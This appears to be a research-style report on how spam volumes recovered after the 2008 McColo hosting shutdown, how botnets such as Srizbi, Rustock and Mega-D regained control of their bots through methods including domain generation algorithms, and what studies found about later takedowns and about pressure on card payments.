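Spam was rising again before the end of November. *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* (Prince, 2008) reported on the 25th that MessageLabs, a mail filtering company owned by Symantec, had seen the volume double in a week. A week later, *Spam levels bounce back* (Martin, 2008) cited estimates from MessageLabs, which put spam at two thirds of its old level, and IronPort, which put it at less than half.

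The companies continued to disagree through the winter. In mid-January McAfee still saw spam down by as much as 40 percent, while Symantec put it at 80 percent of the old level, according to iTnews' *Spammers still reeling from McColo bust*. On 26 January Google reported that spam had risen by 156 percent since November. Because that rise followed a fall of 70 percent, it brought spam back to about 77 percent of the old level (30 percent multiplied by 2.56). The next day Symantec's *January 2009 MessageLabs Intelligence Report* (2009) gave a range of 80 to 90 percent and attributed the growth to new botnets.

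Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) used a seven-day average and dated the full recovery to the second half of March. eWeek noted that MessageLabs had dated it to February. But Symantec's *State of Spam Report* (2009) for April still put spam at 91 percent of its level before the McColo shutdown, and the May edition (2009) put it at 94 percent. Hines (2009) contradicts these figures in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well*, which reported in early February that Symantec was seeing the old volumes again. Hines may have been given MessageLabs' result, since Symantec owned the company by then.

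The table gives spam as a percentage of its level before the disconnection.

| Who measured | November and December 2008 | January 2009 | February 2009 | March to May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 30 | 77 | – | 100 by late March |
| Symantec | 50, then 80 | 80 | – | 91, then 94 |
| MessageLabs | 67 | 80–90 | 100 | – |
| IronPort | 33, then under 50 | – | 100, then a second fall | – |
| Marshal8e6 | 30 | Just over 50 | – | – |
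| University of Washington | 40 | – | 80 | – |

IronPort recorded a second fall in spam after Microsoft updated its removal tool. According to Stern, spam then dropped to the levels of early to mid-2007. Google recorded no such drop, but unusually strong growth in spam over the same quarter.

Mori and colleagues found a similar difference between two of their own observation points. In April 2009, spam was almost back to its old level at the research site but still at about half its peak at the Tokyo company, whose network operator said it remained low in early May.

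The most likely reason is that Srizbi had sent 31 to 45 percent of the Tokyo company's spam but only 11 to 15 percent of the spam at Wisconsin. Different botnets mailed largely different people. When John and colleagues compared the address lists of several botnets, the largest overlap they found was 28 percent. Other botnets could therefore replace Srizbi's volume without mailing the same addresses, and spam would have returned to its earlier level sooner in places where Srizbi had sent less of it.

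It is unknown whether the research site was such a place, because Mori and colleagues had no connection packets from it and could not identify Srizbi there. The site also received very little spam, about 95,000 messages in August 2008, so a single advertising campaign could have changed its total noticeably. The Tokyo company's "half" is relative to its peak in May and June. Its spam in March 2009 was 77 percent of its July 2008 total, and July was the last month on record before the disconnection.

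Nearly everyone who wrote about the fall in spam called it temporary. IronPort's Nilesh Bhandari expected it to last "a few days or a few weeks". It lasted about 12 weeks by IronPort's measurements, about 18 by Google's, and more than five months by Symantec's. Most of the benefit came early. If spam rose in a straight line between the dates for which Google gave figures, the total reduction was about six weeks of normal spam. The true reduction may be larger, because these measurements show only when spam returned to its early November level, and Bhandari said that spam normally rose sharply at that time of year.

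Other disconnections had much shorter effects. Computerworld reported that after Atrivo went offline in September 2008, IronPort saw spam return to normal within three days. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), when two other hosts went offline in 2009, spam recovered in less than a month after 3FN and in two days after Real Host.

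## How did the botnets regain control of their machines?

McColo's disconnection left the bots intact but cut them off from the servers that sent them instructions. *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies* (Hines, 2008) reported that FireEye, a security company that tracked botnet traffic, saw more than 450,000 internet addresses trying to reach the disconnected Srizbi servers. The number of infected computers was probably far lower, since many computers change address. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues) describes a ten-day takeover of a different botnet, Torpig, in which the researchers recorded 1.2 million addresses but identified only about 180,000 infections.

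Phil Hay of Marshal8e6 told Hines that the spammers were no doubt already setting up new control servers, and that their problem was to get back in touch with the bots. Because the bots open the connection, the spammers' ability to reach them depended on whether the bots looked for a domain name or a numerical address. An operator can point a domain name at a new server, but only the network that holds a numerical address can bring that address back online. According to Stewart (2009), most Rustock bots had McColo's numerical addresses written into their code.

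Soon after the disconnection, Joe Stewart of SecureWorks thought Rustock's operators might have lost their bots for good because the bots had no fallback. He thought Srizbi might return because its bots did have one, according to Computerwoche's *Hosting firm takedown bags 500 000 bots*. Rustock eventually recovered, but Srizbi did not.

### McColo's few hours back online

Rustock's operators needed the old addresses to work again, if only briefly. They got their chance on Saturday 15 November, when a bandwidth reseller called Giglinx connected McColo to Telia's network in San Jose, according to Spamhaus. At 7:22 that evening, Pacific time, Ferguson asked the network operators' mailing list why anyone would reconnect McColo. Ross Thomas of the security company Sophos and several others wrote to Telia, whose head of security replied within hours that it was cutting McColo off, according to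 Softpedia's *A few hours of uptime were enough for the online crooks* (2008). Ferguson had reported that McColo was offline again by 10:35 on Sunday morning, when Künzler replied to him.

McColo reconnected no later than 17 November, although some accounts give the date as 19 November. The dated messages on the list support the earlier date, as does a news report from 17 November, *Dodgy ISP McColo briefly comes online, updates botnet* (Kirk, 2008). Hines's article on the stranded bots appeared on 19 November, but it says that McColo had returned "over the weekend". The wrong date may come from press coverage later that week.

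It is less clear how McColo got the connection. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control*, reported that McColo used a backup arrangement with Telia and was online for about 12 hours. A backup contract gives a network a spare link for when its main provider fails. The backup provider has already accepted the customer, so its staff have no reason to investigate when the customer starts using the link. If the contract is with a reseller, the carrier may never have dealt with the customer.

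But a working backup link should have taken over almost at once, and McColo was offline for four days. Thomas also wrote as though Telia had just connected a new customer. McColo may have had an existing agreement that took several days to activate, or it may have made a new deal with the reseller. Either would explain how Telia came to carry McColo while it was in the news.

A few hours were useful because each bot needed to make contact only once. When a Rustock bot reached its old server at McColo, that server could redirect it permanently to another. FireEye saw Rustock bots receive this instruction and switch to a server in Russia, after which they no longer needed McColo.

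Trend Micro also saw McColo sending data to Russia at up to 15 megabytes a second. Twelve hours at that rate would move about 650 gigabytes, far more than redirecting bots requires, so McColo's customers were probably copying the contents of their servers too.

Spam stayed low at first. Late on Saturday evening, Chris Lewis wrote in Ferguson's thread that Rustock and Mega-D were still down more than 95 percent, while Srizbi had briefly reached perhaps a tenth of its former activity. Ferguson suspected that the operators "have priorities at the moment". Moving the bots before sending spam would have made sense, since Telia could end the connection at any time.

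The operators could not move all their bots. Many infected computers were switched off during those hours and missed the new instruction, according to Softpedia's *Major Botnet Resurrection Partially Prevented*. FireEye thought thousands of Rustock bots had probably switched, but Stewart had counted 150,000 Rustock bots in April. Any bot that missed the instruction and had only McColo's addresses to try was still cut off. Spamhaus expected the gangs to make up such losses by infecting many more computers with software that did not try to contact McColo.

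### How Srizbi's bots found a new server

Srizbi's operators could regain control of their bots without McColo. When a Srizbi bot could not reach its usual server, it ran a domain generation algorithm, which computed new domain names from the date. *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (Krebs, 2009) reported that the algorithm produced four new names every 72 hours, though other reports give slightly different numbers.

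A toy version shows how this works. Number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, and start again at a after z. Divide the year into three-day cycles, so that 13 to 15 January is cycle 5. The bot makes four names in each cycle, all three letters long, by this rule:

- The number of the first letter is 7 times the cycle number, plus 5 times the name's place in the list.
- The number of each later letter is 3 times the previous letter's number, plus 1.

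For the first name in cycle 5, the first letter is 7 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 40. Subtracting 26 gives 14, which is n. The next letter is 3 × 14 + 1 = 43, or 17 after subtracting 26, which is q. The last is 3 × 17 + 1 = 52, or 26, which is z. The same rule gives the rest of the list:

| Place in list | Cycle 5 (13–15 January) | Cycle 6 (16–18 January) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nqz | ulk |
| 2 | sfs | zad |
| 3 | xul | epw |
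| 4 | cje | jep |

Suppose that on 13 January the bot's usual server is gone. The bot computes the four names for cycle 5 and looks up nqz, but nobody has registered it. It tries sfs, xul and cje without success, then goes through the list again. Every other bot is looking up the same names.

The operator uses the same rule to compute the same list. On 14 January the operator registers xul and points it at a new server, which can be in any country. The next time a bot looks up xul, it reaches that server, checks that the reply has the form it expects, and downloads new software. The operator does not have to find the bots or get McColo's addresses back.

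The names look random but are predictable, which is also the method's weakness. Anyone who works out the rule from a copy of the malware can list the names for next week or next year. Researchers can sometimes get the names without working out the rule. Krebs describes how Phillip Porras's team at the research institute SRI International studied Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) with a similar mechanism. The team infected test computers, moved their clocks forward and recorded which names the machines looked up.

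### Buying the names first

FireEye worked out Srizbi's algorithm and registered the names before the operators could, so bots that looked them up did not find the operators' servers. Fengmin Gong of FireEye said the company had registered "a couple hundred" names before deciding it could not afford to continue, according to Keizer (2008), in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*. Krebs dates the operators' return to 25 November, a day after FireEye stopped. The operators registered the names for the next cycle and pointed them at servers in Estonia.

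At four names every three days, 200 names would have lasted five months, but FireEye gave up about two weeks after McColo went offline. This was probably because different versions of Srizbi had different lists and FireEye had to cover them all. Stone-Gross and colleagues put the price of a name at $5 to $10 a year, so 200 names would have cost $1,000 to $2,000, and buying that many every two weeks would have cost $26,000 to $52,000 over a year. That is far less than the spam cost, but FireEye was paying alone.

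The operators' costs were much lower, because a defender must hold every name in every cycle, while an operator needs only one name once. If the defender misses a name, the operator can use it to give the bots new software that uses new servers or a new algorithm, which makes the defender's list and all the earlier purchases useless for those bots.

Even a small chance of missing each name also adds up over many names. Suppose a defender has a 99 percent chance of securing any one name, independently of the others. With four names per cycle and ten cycles in a month, the chance of securing all 40 is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 percent. The operator would get at least one name in about one month out of three. Conficker's bots at first looked up 250 names a day, and the same defender would secure all of those on only about 8 percent of days.

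An operator can lengthen the list of domain names with a small change to the code. Later versions of Conficker generated 50,000 names a day, and Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that registering them all would cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year. They concluded that buying names could not work in the long term and that defenders needed more help from the companies that register them.

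Conficker's opponents got some of that help. Many of them had watched FireEye run out of money, and they went to the registries, which manage domain endings such as .com and can withhold names without buying them. The contracts for .com, .net and .org did not allow this. But according to Krebs, ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, waived the restriction for names that Conficker's bots would look up and persuaded registries abroad, including China's, to set names aside too.

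A defender can manage with fewer names by imitating the control server. Torpig's bots tried their names in order and stopped at the first server that gave a valid reply. Its controllers had not registered all the names in advance, so Stone-Gross and colleagues registered some and imitated the control server's replies, which the bots accepted. A defender who can't imitate the replies has to own every name on the list.

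Stewart thought whoever held Srizbi's domain names might be in that position, because the bots were getting no new instructions. According to iTnews' *Spam levels to rise as Srizbi botnet returns*, FireEye wrote that it had had "near complete control" and expected people to ask how the operators had then managed to update the botnet. Gong said the names were only meant to buy time. FireEye had identified more than 100,000 infected computers and was discussing with Microsoft, VeriSign and the registrar Network Solutions how to reach their owners.

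### Thirteen hours in Estonia

Once Srizbi's bots could reach the Estonian servers, they received a new version of the software and an order to send spam in Russian. FireEye's Alex Lanstein thought this was probably a test before a larger campaign in English. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* reported that about 100,000 bots could have connected in the roughly 13 hours the servers were reachable. Nobody knew how many did, because many computers were probably switched off. domain-b's *Spam volume expected to increase with Botnet coming back to life* (2008) cited reports of at least 50,000.

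The servers belonged to customers of Starline Web Services, a very small provider in Tallinn. Starline cut them off, according to Computerwoche's *Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet*, and Estonia's computer emergency response team (CERT) confirmed that the sites were down. Lanstein said he was not free to discuss the details. According to a Slashdot summary, *Estonian ISP Shuts Srizbi Back Down, For Now*, the larger provider Linxtelecom instead demanded that Starline itself go offline. The summary is weak evidence, but pressure from a larger provider would help explain the speed of the shutdown.

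Starline bought its own connection from Compic, another Estonian company, which CERT had often complained about. Tarmo Randel of CERT said that Compic's response depended "on how loud we scream", according to DV Hardware's *Estonian ISP cuts off Srizbi botnet control servers* (2008). Compic usually acted quickly if CERT copied in the criminal police.

After losing the Estonian servers, Srizbi's operators still had one control server running in Frankfurt when The Register published its report, and the algorithm would soon produce more domain names. The operators had written the Estonian addresses into the new version of the software, which again tied their bots to a single host, though this time they may not have planned to stay there long.

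### Why did Srizbi fade?

Mega-D was the quickest of the three to recover. By 8 December it was sending up to 48 percent of the spam caught in Marshal8e6's traps, according to The Register's *Penis pill botnet awakens after McColo shutdown* (2008). Its operators had new control servers and had substantially altered the bots. They were also using message templates that Marshal8e6 had previously seen only from Rustock, so either they had copied a rival or they were working with it. The report does not explain how the operators regained contact with their bots.

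Sources disagree about whether Rustock recovered. On 26 November, MessageLabs' Matt Sergeant described it as "back with a vengeance" in Symantec's *Spam Levels Rise Again, Post-McColo* (2008). Two weeks later, in Keizer's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets* (2008), Stewart called reports that Rustock and Srizbi had returned "mostly untrue". He said that some of the people who controlled parts of these botnets had regained them and others had not. Both men may have been partly right if Rustock's operators had redirected only some of its bots.

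| | Srizbi | Rustock | Mega-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2008 | Briefly at about 10% of normal | More than 95% down | More than 95% down |
| Early December 2008 | Silent after a brief return | Partly recovered | Back at its original strength |
| Mid-January 2009 | Still down | 130,000 bots | 120,000 bots |

The January counts are Stewart's, and the true numbers are uncertain. MessageLabs put Mega-D at 660,000 bots at around the same time, according to ITBusiness.ca. Rustock clearly grew later, though, and by July 2009 it was sending 45 percent of all spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Five botnets responsible for 75% of spam sent* (2009). A campaign crippled Mega-D in late 2009, and Rustock lasted until its takedown in 2011.

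Srizbi had the better fallback, so a lack of technical means does not explain why it faded. FireEye's domain purchases and the Estonian disconnection clearly hurt it, but they do not explain why its operators left bots alone that they could still have regained. In December, Stewart could see Srizbi bots looking up domain names that nobody had registered, and the operators could have regained those bots for the price of one domain name.

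Stewart suspected a business decision. A botnet shrinks while its operator is away, because people clean or replace their computers, and after a few weeks it may be easier to build a new botnet. The customers had also left, since spammers could easily switch to another botnet. Cutwail, which had lost little in the McColo shutdown, sent more spam soon afterwards, probably because it had gained some of those customers.

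Srizbi's operators probably had a replacement botnet as well. According to eWeek, Cisco's researchers believed that the same people now controlled Xarvester, which had been a minor botnet. The two botnets shared some machines and used the same program to manage spam campaigns. If Cisco was right, the operators stayed in business and gave up only the old bots. Microsoft's removal tool cleaned up most of what was left of Srizbi in February 2009.

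The Bobax botnet, also called Kraken, also had a domain generation algorithm. It relied on a single, non-criminal hosting provider, which shut down all the botnet's control servers on 18 December 2008. By mid-January, Stewart had seen no spam from Bobax, but he thought it was too early to call it dead. An operator can use a domain generation algorithm to regain control of a botnet, but will do so only if the remaining bots seem worth the effort.

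Rustock's operators changed how their bots found them. By January they were relying more on domain names and less on fixed addresses, Stewart said in *Botnets' Landscape Changes as Spammers Get Back in the Swing of Things* (Prince, 2009). Webroot dates their use of several hosting companies, including McColo, to 2008, but most of the bots must still have depended on McColo in November, because they went quiet when it was disconnected. Other operators adapted too. At the end of 2009, MessageLabs' Paul Wood said in iTnews' *Stronger botnets and increased spam detections in 2009* that botnets now took a couple of days to recover when a host went offline, compared with a few weeks after McColo.

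## Which later takedowns had lasting effects?

After McColo, companies and police acted against botnets by disconnecting hosts, taking over domain names, seizing servers and arresting operators. *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) compared twelve takedowns using data from one spam trap, which had received more than 127 billion messages from 440 million internet addresses over ten years. The study covered 260 internet providers in 60 countries.

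### Measuring a takedown's effect

A large provider has more infected customers than a small one, so Edwards and colleagues divided the number of addresses sending spam by the number of customers:

W = A / C

A is the number of a provider's addresses that sent spam to the trap on an average day in a given week, and C is the provider's number of customers. Edwards and colleagues called W "wickedness", but this report uses the plainer name "sender rate". A provider with a million customers and 500 spam-sending addresses has a sender rate of 0.05 percent. For all the providers together, the rate varied between 0.00091 and 0.33 percent over the ten years. A single provider's rate could change much faster, and at one provider in Pakistan it rose more than 800-fold in one week of April 2011.

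With jumps like that, a simple comparison of the weeks before and after a takedown can easily mislead. Edwards and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that predicted each provider's rate, mainly from its rate the week before. The model also made small adjustments for national income, the rates at nearby providers and the provider's position in the network. For each takedown they then added a coefficient, b, for the week it happened and for each of the next six weeks. Each b measures how far the rate moved away from what the model would otherwise have predicted. The model uses logarithms, so the weekly coefficients can be added together to give the total change:

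cumulative change = e^(b₀ + b₁ + … + b₆) − 1

Edwards and colleagues counted any coefficient that was not statistically significant as zero.

In the first week after McColo's disconnection, the sender rate fell by 17.4 percent (b₀ is about −0.19). Over six weeks it rose by a net 44.6 percent (the coefficients sum to about 0.37). The later weeks therefore contributed about 0.56, which means the rate rose by about 75 percent from its first-week level (e^0.56 is about 1.75).

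The table shows ten of the twelve takedowns.

| Takedown | Method | First week | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Communications cut | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa, December 2009 | Control servers taken over | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac, March 2010 | Communications cut | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Bredolab, October 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, March 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
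| Coreflood, April 2011 | Communications cut | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos, September 2011 | Communications cut | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Hermes-Carberp, June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum, July 2012 | Communications cut | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, January 2013 | Communications cut | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Six of the twelve takedowns lowered the rate in the first week, but after six weeks it was lower in only three cases: Waledac, Bredolab and Rustock. The Waledac takedown had only a small effect. Bredolab and Rustock were the only takedowns in which the authorities physically seized servers.

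If seizure made no difference, the chance that both seizures would be among the three lasting takedowns would be about 1 in 22. That is suggestive, but Edwards and colleagues noticed the pattern only after they had the results, and in any set of twelve events the most successful ones will share some feature.

Both results are also hard to interpret. Coreflood's takedown came four weeks after Rustock's, and the model cannot separate the effects of takedowns whose six-week periods overlap. The Coreflood row therefore gives a combined effect for both botnets, and it ends with a rise of 13.8 percent. If that rise followed Rustock's fall of 13.9 percent, the rate at the end of May 2011 was only about 2 percent below its starting level (0.861 × 1.138 = 0.98). Bredolab's row also gives a combined effect, because Spamit.com, a programme that paid spammers to advertise online pharmacies, had closed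 itself down four weeks earlier.

### Other explanations for the results

A botnet takedown affects providers everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected group to use for comparison. Edwards and colleagues could compare the sender rate only with their model's prediction, so their estimate of a takedown's effect includes the effects of anything else that happened in the same weeks. After McColo went offline, for example, Cutwail gained customers and Mega-D's operators rebuilt their botnet. The 114 percent rise after the Virut takedown may likewise have been mostly due to other events.

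The timing of the two seizures may also make them look more effective than they were. In the model, a long decline in the sender rate began in December 2010, between the Bredolab and Rustock takedowns. Edwards and colleagues thought better spam filters might explain the decline. If so, the rate was about to fall anyway when Bredolab was seized, and was already falling when Rustock was.

All the data came from one spam trap, which may have attracted mail from only a few unsophisticated gangs. Its trend matched Spamhaus's until mid-2012, when Spamhaus recorded a brief rise in spam and the trap did not. The results for Grum and Virut are the least reliable because they come from after that point.

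Six weeks is also a short time for an effect to count as lasting. Edwards and colleagues stopped there because they could not use the model to attribute any later changes to a takedown. The takedowns may still have had effects after that.

Changes in the sender rate differed widely between places, which the global figures don't show. Six weeks after Grum's takedown, the rate had fallen significantly in South America and risen in the rest of the world. After the Bredolab takedown, it nearly doubled in the Czech Republic, although it fell worldwide. Edwards and colleagues suggested that botnet operators who lose machines in one region may look for new ones in another, which would mean that takedowns displace infected computers as well as servers. They did not test this, and with so many combinations of country and takedown, some large changes will occur by chance.

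### Why did spam stay low if more machines were sending it?

The number of machines sending spam rose by 44.6 percent after McColo's disconnection, while the volume of spam stayed well below its old level into January 2009. These measurements can both be right, because each machine may have sent fewer messages. For example, 100 machines sending 1,000 messages a day each would send 100,000 in total, while 145 machines sending 500 each would send 72,500.

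Something like this may have happened. Srizbi's bots had sent an enormous amount of mail, and Spamhaus expected the gangs to replace lost bots by infecting many more computers. Multiple infections could also explain why the sender rate fell by only 17 percent in the first week, while most observers saw spam volume fall by 50 to 70 percent. A computer that lost contact with one botnet but kept sending spam for another would still have been counted.

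One remark by Edwards and colleagues weakens this explanation. They also ran their analysis with messages per customer instead of addresses per customer and reported "essentially identical results", though they did not publish the figures. If that includes the McColo result, the trap received more messages, and received them from more machines. The likelier explanation would then be that the trap received mail from an unusual mix of botnets, since different botnets mailed largely different addresses. The volume measurements are better evidence of how much spam people were sent after McColo, because several companies and a university independently recorded a fall that lasted weeks or months.

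### Mega-D, November 2009

Mega-D gained more than any other botnet from McColo's disconnection, according to Nisbet (2009), in *Mega-D (aka Ozdok) crippled*. A year later, FireEye, the company that had run out of money to buy Srizbi's domain names, targeted Mega-D. Computerworld's *Good guys bring down Mega-D botnet* put the botnet's size at 250,000 computers. Atif Mushtaq of FireEye had studied its software for two years, and he and two colleagues planned to block every way its bots could find a control server.

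FireEye started with the companies hosting Mega-D's control servers, as the campaigners against McColo had started with its upstream providers. The American hosts shut down the servers, but the overseas hosts did not. FireEye then asked domain registrars to point Mega-D's existing domain names at nothing, so that bots could not find the overseas servers. According to Computerwoche, FireEye and the registrars also claimed the spare names listed in the bots' code. They pointed these at a sinkhole, a server that records each bot's attempt to check in but gives it no orders. DaniWeb reported that bots from 264,784 addresses contacted the sinkhole in the first 24 hours, and that many of the names FireEye had complained about still seemed to be working.

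The gaps did not save the botnet. MessageLabs saw Mega-D's share of all spam drop from 11.8 percent on 1 November to less than 0.1 percent three days later. Quarterman and Whinston, in *FireEye's Ozdok Botnet Takedown In Spam Blocklists and Volume*, recorded a fall from 3.5 million messages to 8,600 in their own data. ("Ozdok" is another name for Mega-D.)

Total spam hardly changed. Quarterman and Whinston found a slight, brief dip on 7 November at the North American networks that sent the most spam. This may have been noise, since the same networks had shown a bigger dip on 2 November, before the takedown. Spam at one Comcast network soon rose rapidly, and Quarterman and Whinston wondered whether a more prolific botnet had taken over.

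Mega-D's bots also had a domain generation algorithm, and Georgetown University's *Information Assurance* judged that registering the algorithm's new domain names every day was unsustainable. Alex Lanstein of FireEye thought the bots had not returned because Shadowserver quickly used the sinkhole's records to get infected computers cleaned. A cleaned computer no longer contacts the algorithm's domains, whoever owns them.

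### Rustock, March 2011

The Rustock botnet had recovered from McColo's disconnection and grown. At its height in 2010 it sent 47.5 percent of the world's spam, according to Symantec figures in iTnews' *Microsoft details Rustock botnet takedown*. By 2011 its operators had more than 100 control servers, nearly all of them in the United States and many at small hosting companies. Krebs on Security (2011) calculated from FireEye's records that a Rustock control server lasted 251 days on average.

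These were apparently ordinary hosts, and Microsoft did not accuse them of helping the botnet. One of them, Wholesale Internet in Kansas City, hosted 16 of the servers. Its chief technology officer, Aaron Wendel, said that "we never heard of Rustock until Wednesday", the day of the takedown. Spamhaus and Shadowserver replied that they had sent the company several reports in the previous six months. Rustock's operators could apparently rely on a host that overlooked complaints, without needing one that promised to ignore them.

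Microsoft spent about six months preparing the takedown, and kept it secret from the operators. It sued them without knowing their names and relied on the Lanham Act, an American trademark law. Under this law, a court can order the seizure of counterfeit goods without warning and hold a hearing several days later. Rustock's spam misused the trademarks of Microsoft and the drug company Pfizer, so Microsoft argued that the control servers would contain message templates with those trademarks on them. (Mark Rasch, a former prosecutor, objected that a hard drive may also hold a great deal of information unrelated to the case.)

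On 16 March 2011, US marshals and Microsoft staff went to five hosting companies in seven cities and removed or copied the drives. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) describes the other steps. Upstream providers helped cut off the IP addresses written into the bots' code. Dutch police dealt with servers outside the United States, and a Chinese response team blocked domain names that the bots might try later. The court gave Microsoft control of more than 1,500 domain names, and the company bought others that were still unregistered.

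Rustock's output fell to almost nothing at 14:45 GMT, according to the Composite Block List, a project that collects data for Spamhaus. In the preceding weeks, the botnet had regularly produced bursts that made up 80 percent of all spam. The 20 percent fall in Edwards and colleagues' sender rate is small by comparison, probably because each Rustock bot sent far more mail than other infected machines did. Microsoft watched one Rustock bot send 7,500 messages in 45 minutes.

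Rustock did not come back. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* reported that the botnet was still inactive and that the number of infected computers had fallen by almost half. Clean-up had also slowly reduced infections from Waledac, a smaller botnet whose domain names Microsoft had taken over by court order in February 2010. Microsoft counted 70,000 to 80,000 infected addresses at the time and just over 22,000 a year later, though it attributed part of the fall to natural decay.

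In 2008 Rustock's operators regained bots when McColo came back online for a few hours. In 2011 a new connection would have been little use to them, because Microsoft had seized the drives. But Microsoft also took away the fixed addresses and domain names at about the same time, so Rustock's case cannot show whether the seizure mattered more than the operation's thoroughness. Mega-D's operators lost control without any seizure, which suggests that thoroughness mattered a good deal.

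In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues also stressed thoroughness but thought that action against domain names would usually be enough. Their system starts with a botnet's known domain names and searches old records for other names that pointed to the same servers. It then runs the botnet's software and simulates the loss of its usual control servers to find out whether the software has a fallback. They concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of 45 active botnets through domain names alone.

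That is a forecast of what bots could still reach. Edwards and colleagues objected that Nadji and colleagues had studied past takedowns over only two weeks, too short a time to see operators recover. Operators may also regain their domains. Nadji and colleagues report that the people behind Mariposa bribed a registrar to return control of its domains, which may help explain why the sender rate rose after that takedown.

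### Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre, 2015

Later operators spread their servers more widely. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware operations through takedowns in late 2015. It used records of downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's products, sampled one day a week for a year. The records show which servers delivered the malware and how often, so they measure how it spread, whereas Edwards and colleagues had measured spam.

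Dridex was malware that stole bank login details. Police arrested one of its operators in August 2015, and from October to December the authorities redirected its domain names to a sinkhole. During those two months Dridex's operators used more and more download servers, in up to 35 countries, and the number kept growing until the end of February 2016. Much of the growth was in the United States, and some in Britain, the two countries leading the action. Ife and colleagues suggested that the operators might have been retaliating, which criminologists call defiance. Simpler explanations are that the arrest had warned the operators, and that the sinkhole may have affected only the servers that sent commands to the bots, not those that delivered the malware.

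The December 2015 action against Dorkbot combined a sinkhole with the seizure of servers. Dorkbot's use of servers dropped sharply but briefly, and Ife and colleagues found no long-term effect. Its operators had already been moving between main servers in Germany, Poland, France and the Netherlands, and they continued to do so. Seizure is therefore not enough to make a takedown last. The operators probably kept servers in reserve that the authorities did not seize.

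Upatre only installed other malware, chiefly Dyre, another program for stealing from bank accounts. In November 2015, Russian police arrested people behind Dyre and seized equipment. Upatre's activity fell over the following weeks. Before the arrests it had spread largely through email services such as Yahoo's, but from mid-April 2016 it relied on a file-hosting site and on Russian domain names that an algorithm had probably generated. On one day Ife and colleagues found 139 of these names, clustered on the same few addresses.

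Ife and colleagues treated this as displacement, but the change came five months after the arrests. The police had also acted against Dyre's operators, not Upatre's, and it is unclear what the two shared. Ife and colleagues acknowledged that they could only speculate about causes, partly because the authorities had published few details of their actions. Still, none of the three operations ended in the weeks after its takedown, and Dridex and Upatre both later used servers or domains that the authorities had not touched.

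### Pressure on payments

A spammer who loses a server can rent another cheaply, but a bank that will process card payments for counterfeit pills is much harder to replace. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how spammers usually sent customers to shops run by "affiliate programmes" instead of selling anything themselves. The programmes handled payment and delivery and paid the spammer a commission, typically 40 percent for pharmaceuticals. At one large online pharmacy, more than 95 percent of revenue came through card networks such as Visa.

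To accept cards, a shop needs an account with an acquiring bank, which collects the money from the customer's bank through the card network. The acquiring bank is liable if customers demand refunds, so few banks accept high-risk shops. Those that do often withhold 10 percent of the shop's revenue for three to six months as security. Earlier research by members of the same group had found that three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods they studied. A programme that lost its bank could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue and spend weeks finding another bank, whereas replacing a domain name took minutes and a few dollars.

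In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for these shops and raised its fines, and brand owners began to complain systematically. A brand owner would buy something from a shop, use the card record to identify the acquiring bank, and complain to the card network, which could fine the bank if it kept the shop as a customer.

McCoy and colleagues tested the results by making their own purchases. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 40 affiliate programmes, and 429 went through. They also had data on about 170 complaints. After a complaint, the shop's account nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened to the next purchase from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

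| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced programmes to change banks. The share with no further sales was almost the same with or without a complaint, so on these figures complaints did not often put a programme out of business. The result differed between the two trades, though. Among sellers of counterfeit software, the share with no further sales was 38 percent after a complaint and 18 percent without one. For pharmacies, it was 13 percent after a complaint and 18 percent without one. These percentages are rough because the complaint group had only 16 software accounts and 32 pharmacy accounts.

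Other evidence supports the result for software. One large software company had complained about every programme that sold its products, and complained again each time a programme opened a new account. In late November 2011 the programme OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and asked them to stop sending customers. Someone wrote on a Russian-language forum that all the software programmes had closed, but two survived by dropping the company's products, which left it with no grounds for further complaints. The campaign against pharmacies was less complete, and their trade was larger and more profitable.

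The pharmacies that stayed open had to protect themselves from test purchases, and they lost real customers as a result. Some telephoned buyers or asked for a scan of a driving licence. After one programme introduced an identity check, a spammer complained that only about 10 percent of orders were completed. Other programmes sold generic drugs instead of branded ones or disguised the type of goods. When the study began, about 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by its last two months about 70 percent carried a false one. Some programmes tried PayPal, Western Union or Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues saw little sign that these could replace cards.

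McCoy and colleagues measured bank accounts and sales, not spam. Edwards and colleagues used a model to find a second change in how the sender rate behaved, in June 2012, and proposed the payment restrictions as a possible cause. They concluded that measures other than botnet takedowns were probably the main reason for the long decline in spam. The change came a year after Visa changed its rules, which is consistent with their proposal, but better filters were also making spam less profitable during those years, and the model cannot separate the two effects.

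Pressure on banks only works against criminals who need to accept card payments. Dridex's operators stole directly from their victims' bank accounts, so they did not need a shop's account with an acquiring bank.

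## How do criminal hosting companies survive disconnection today?

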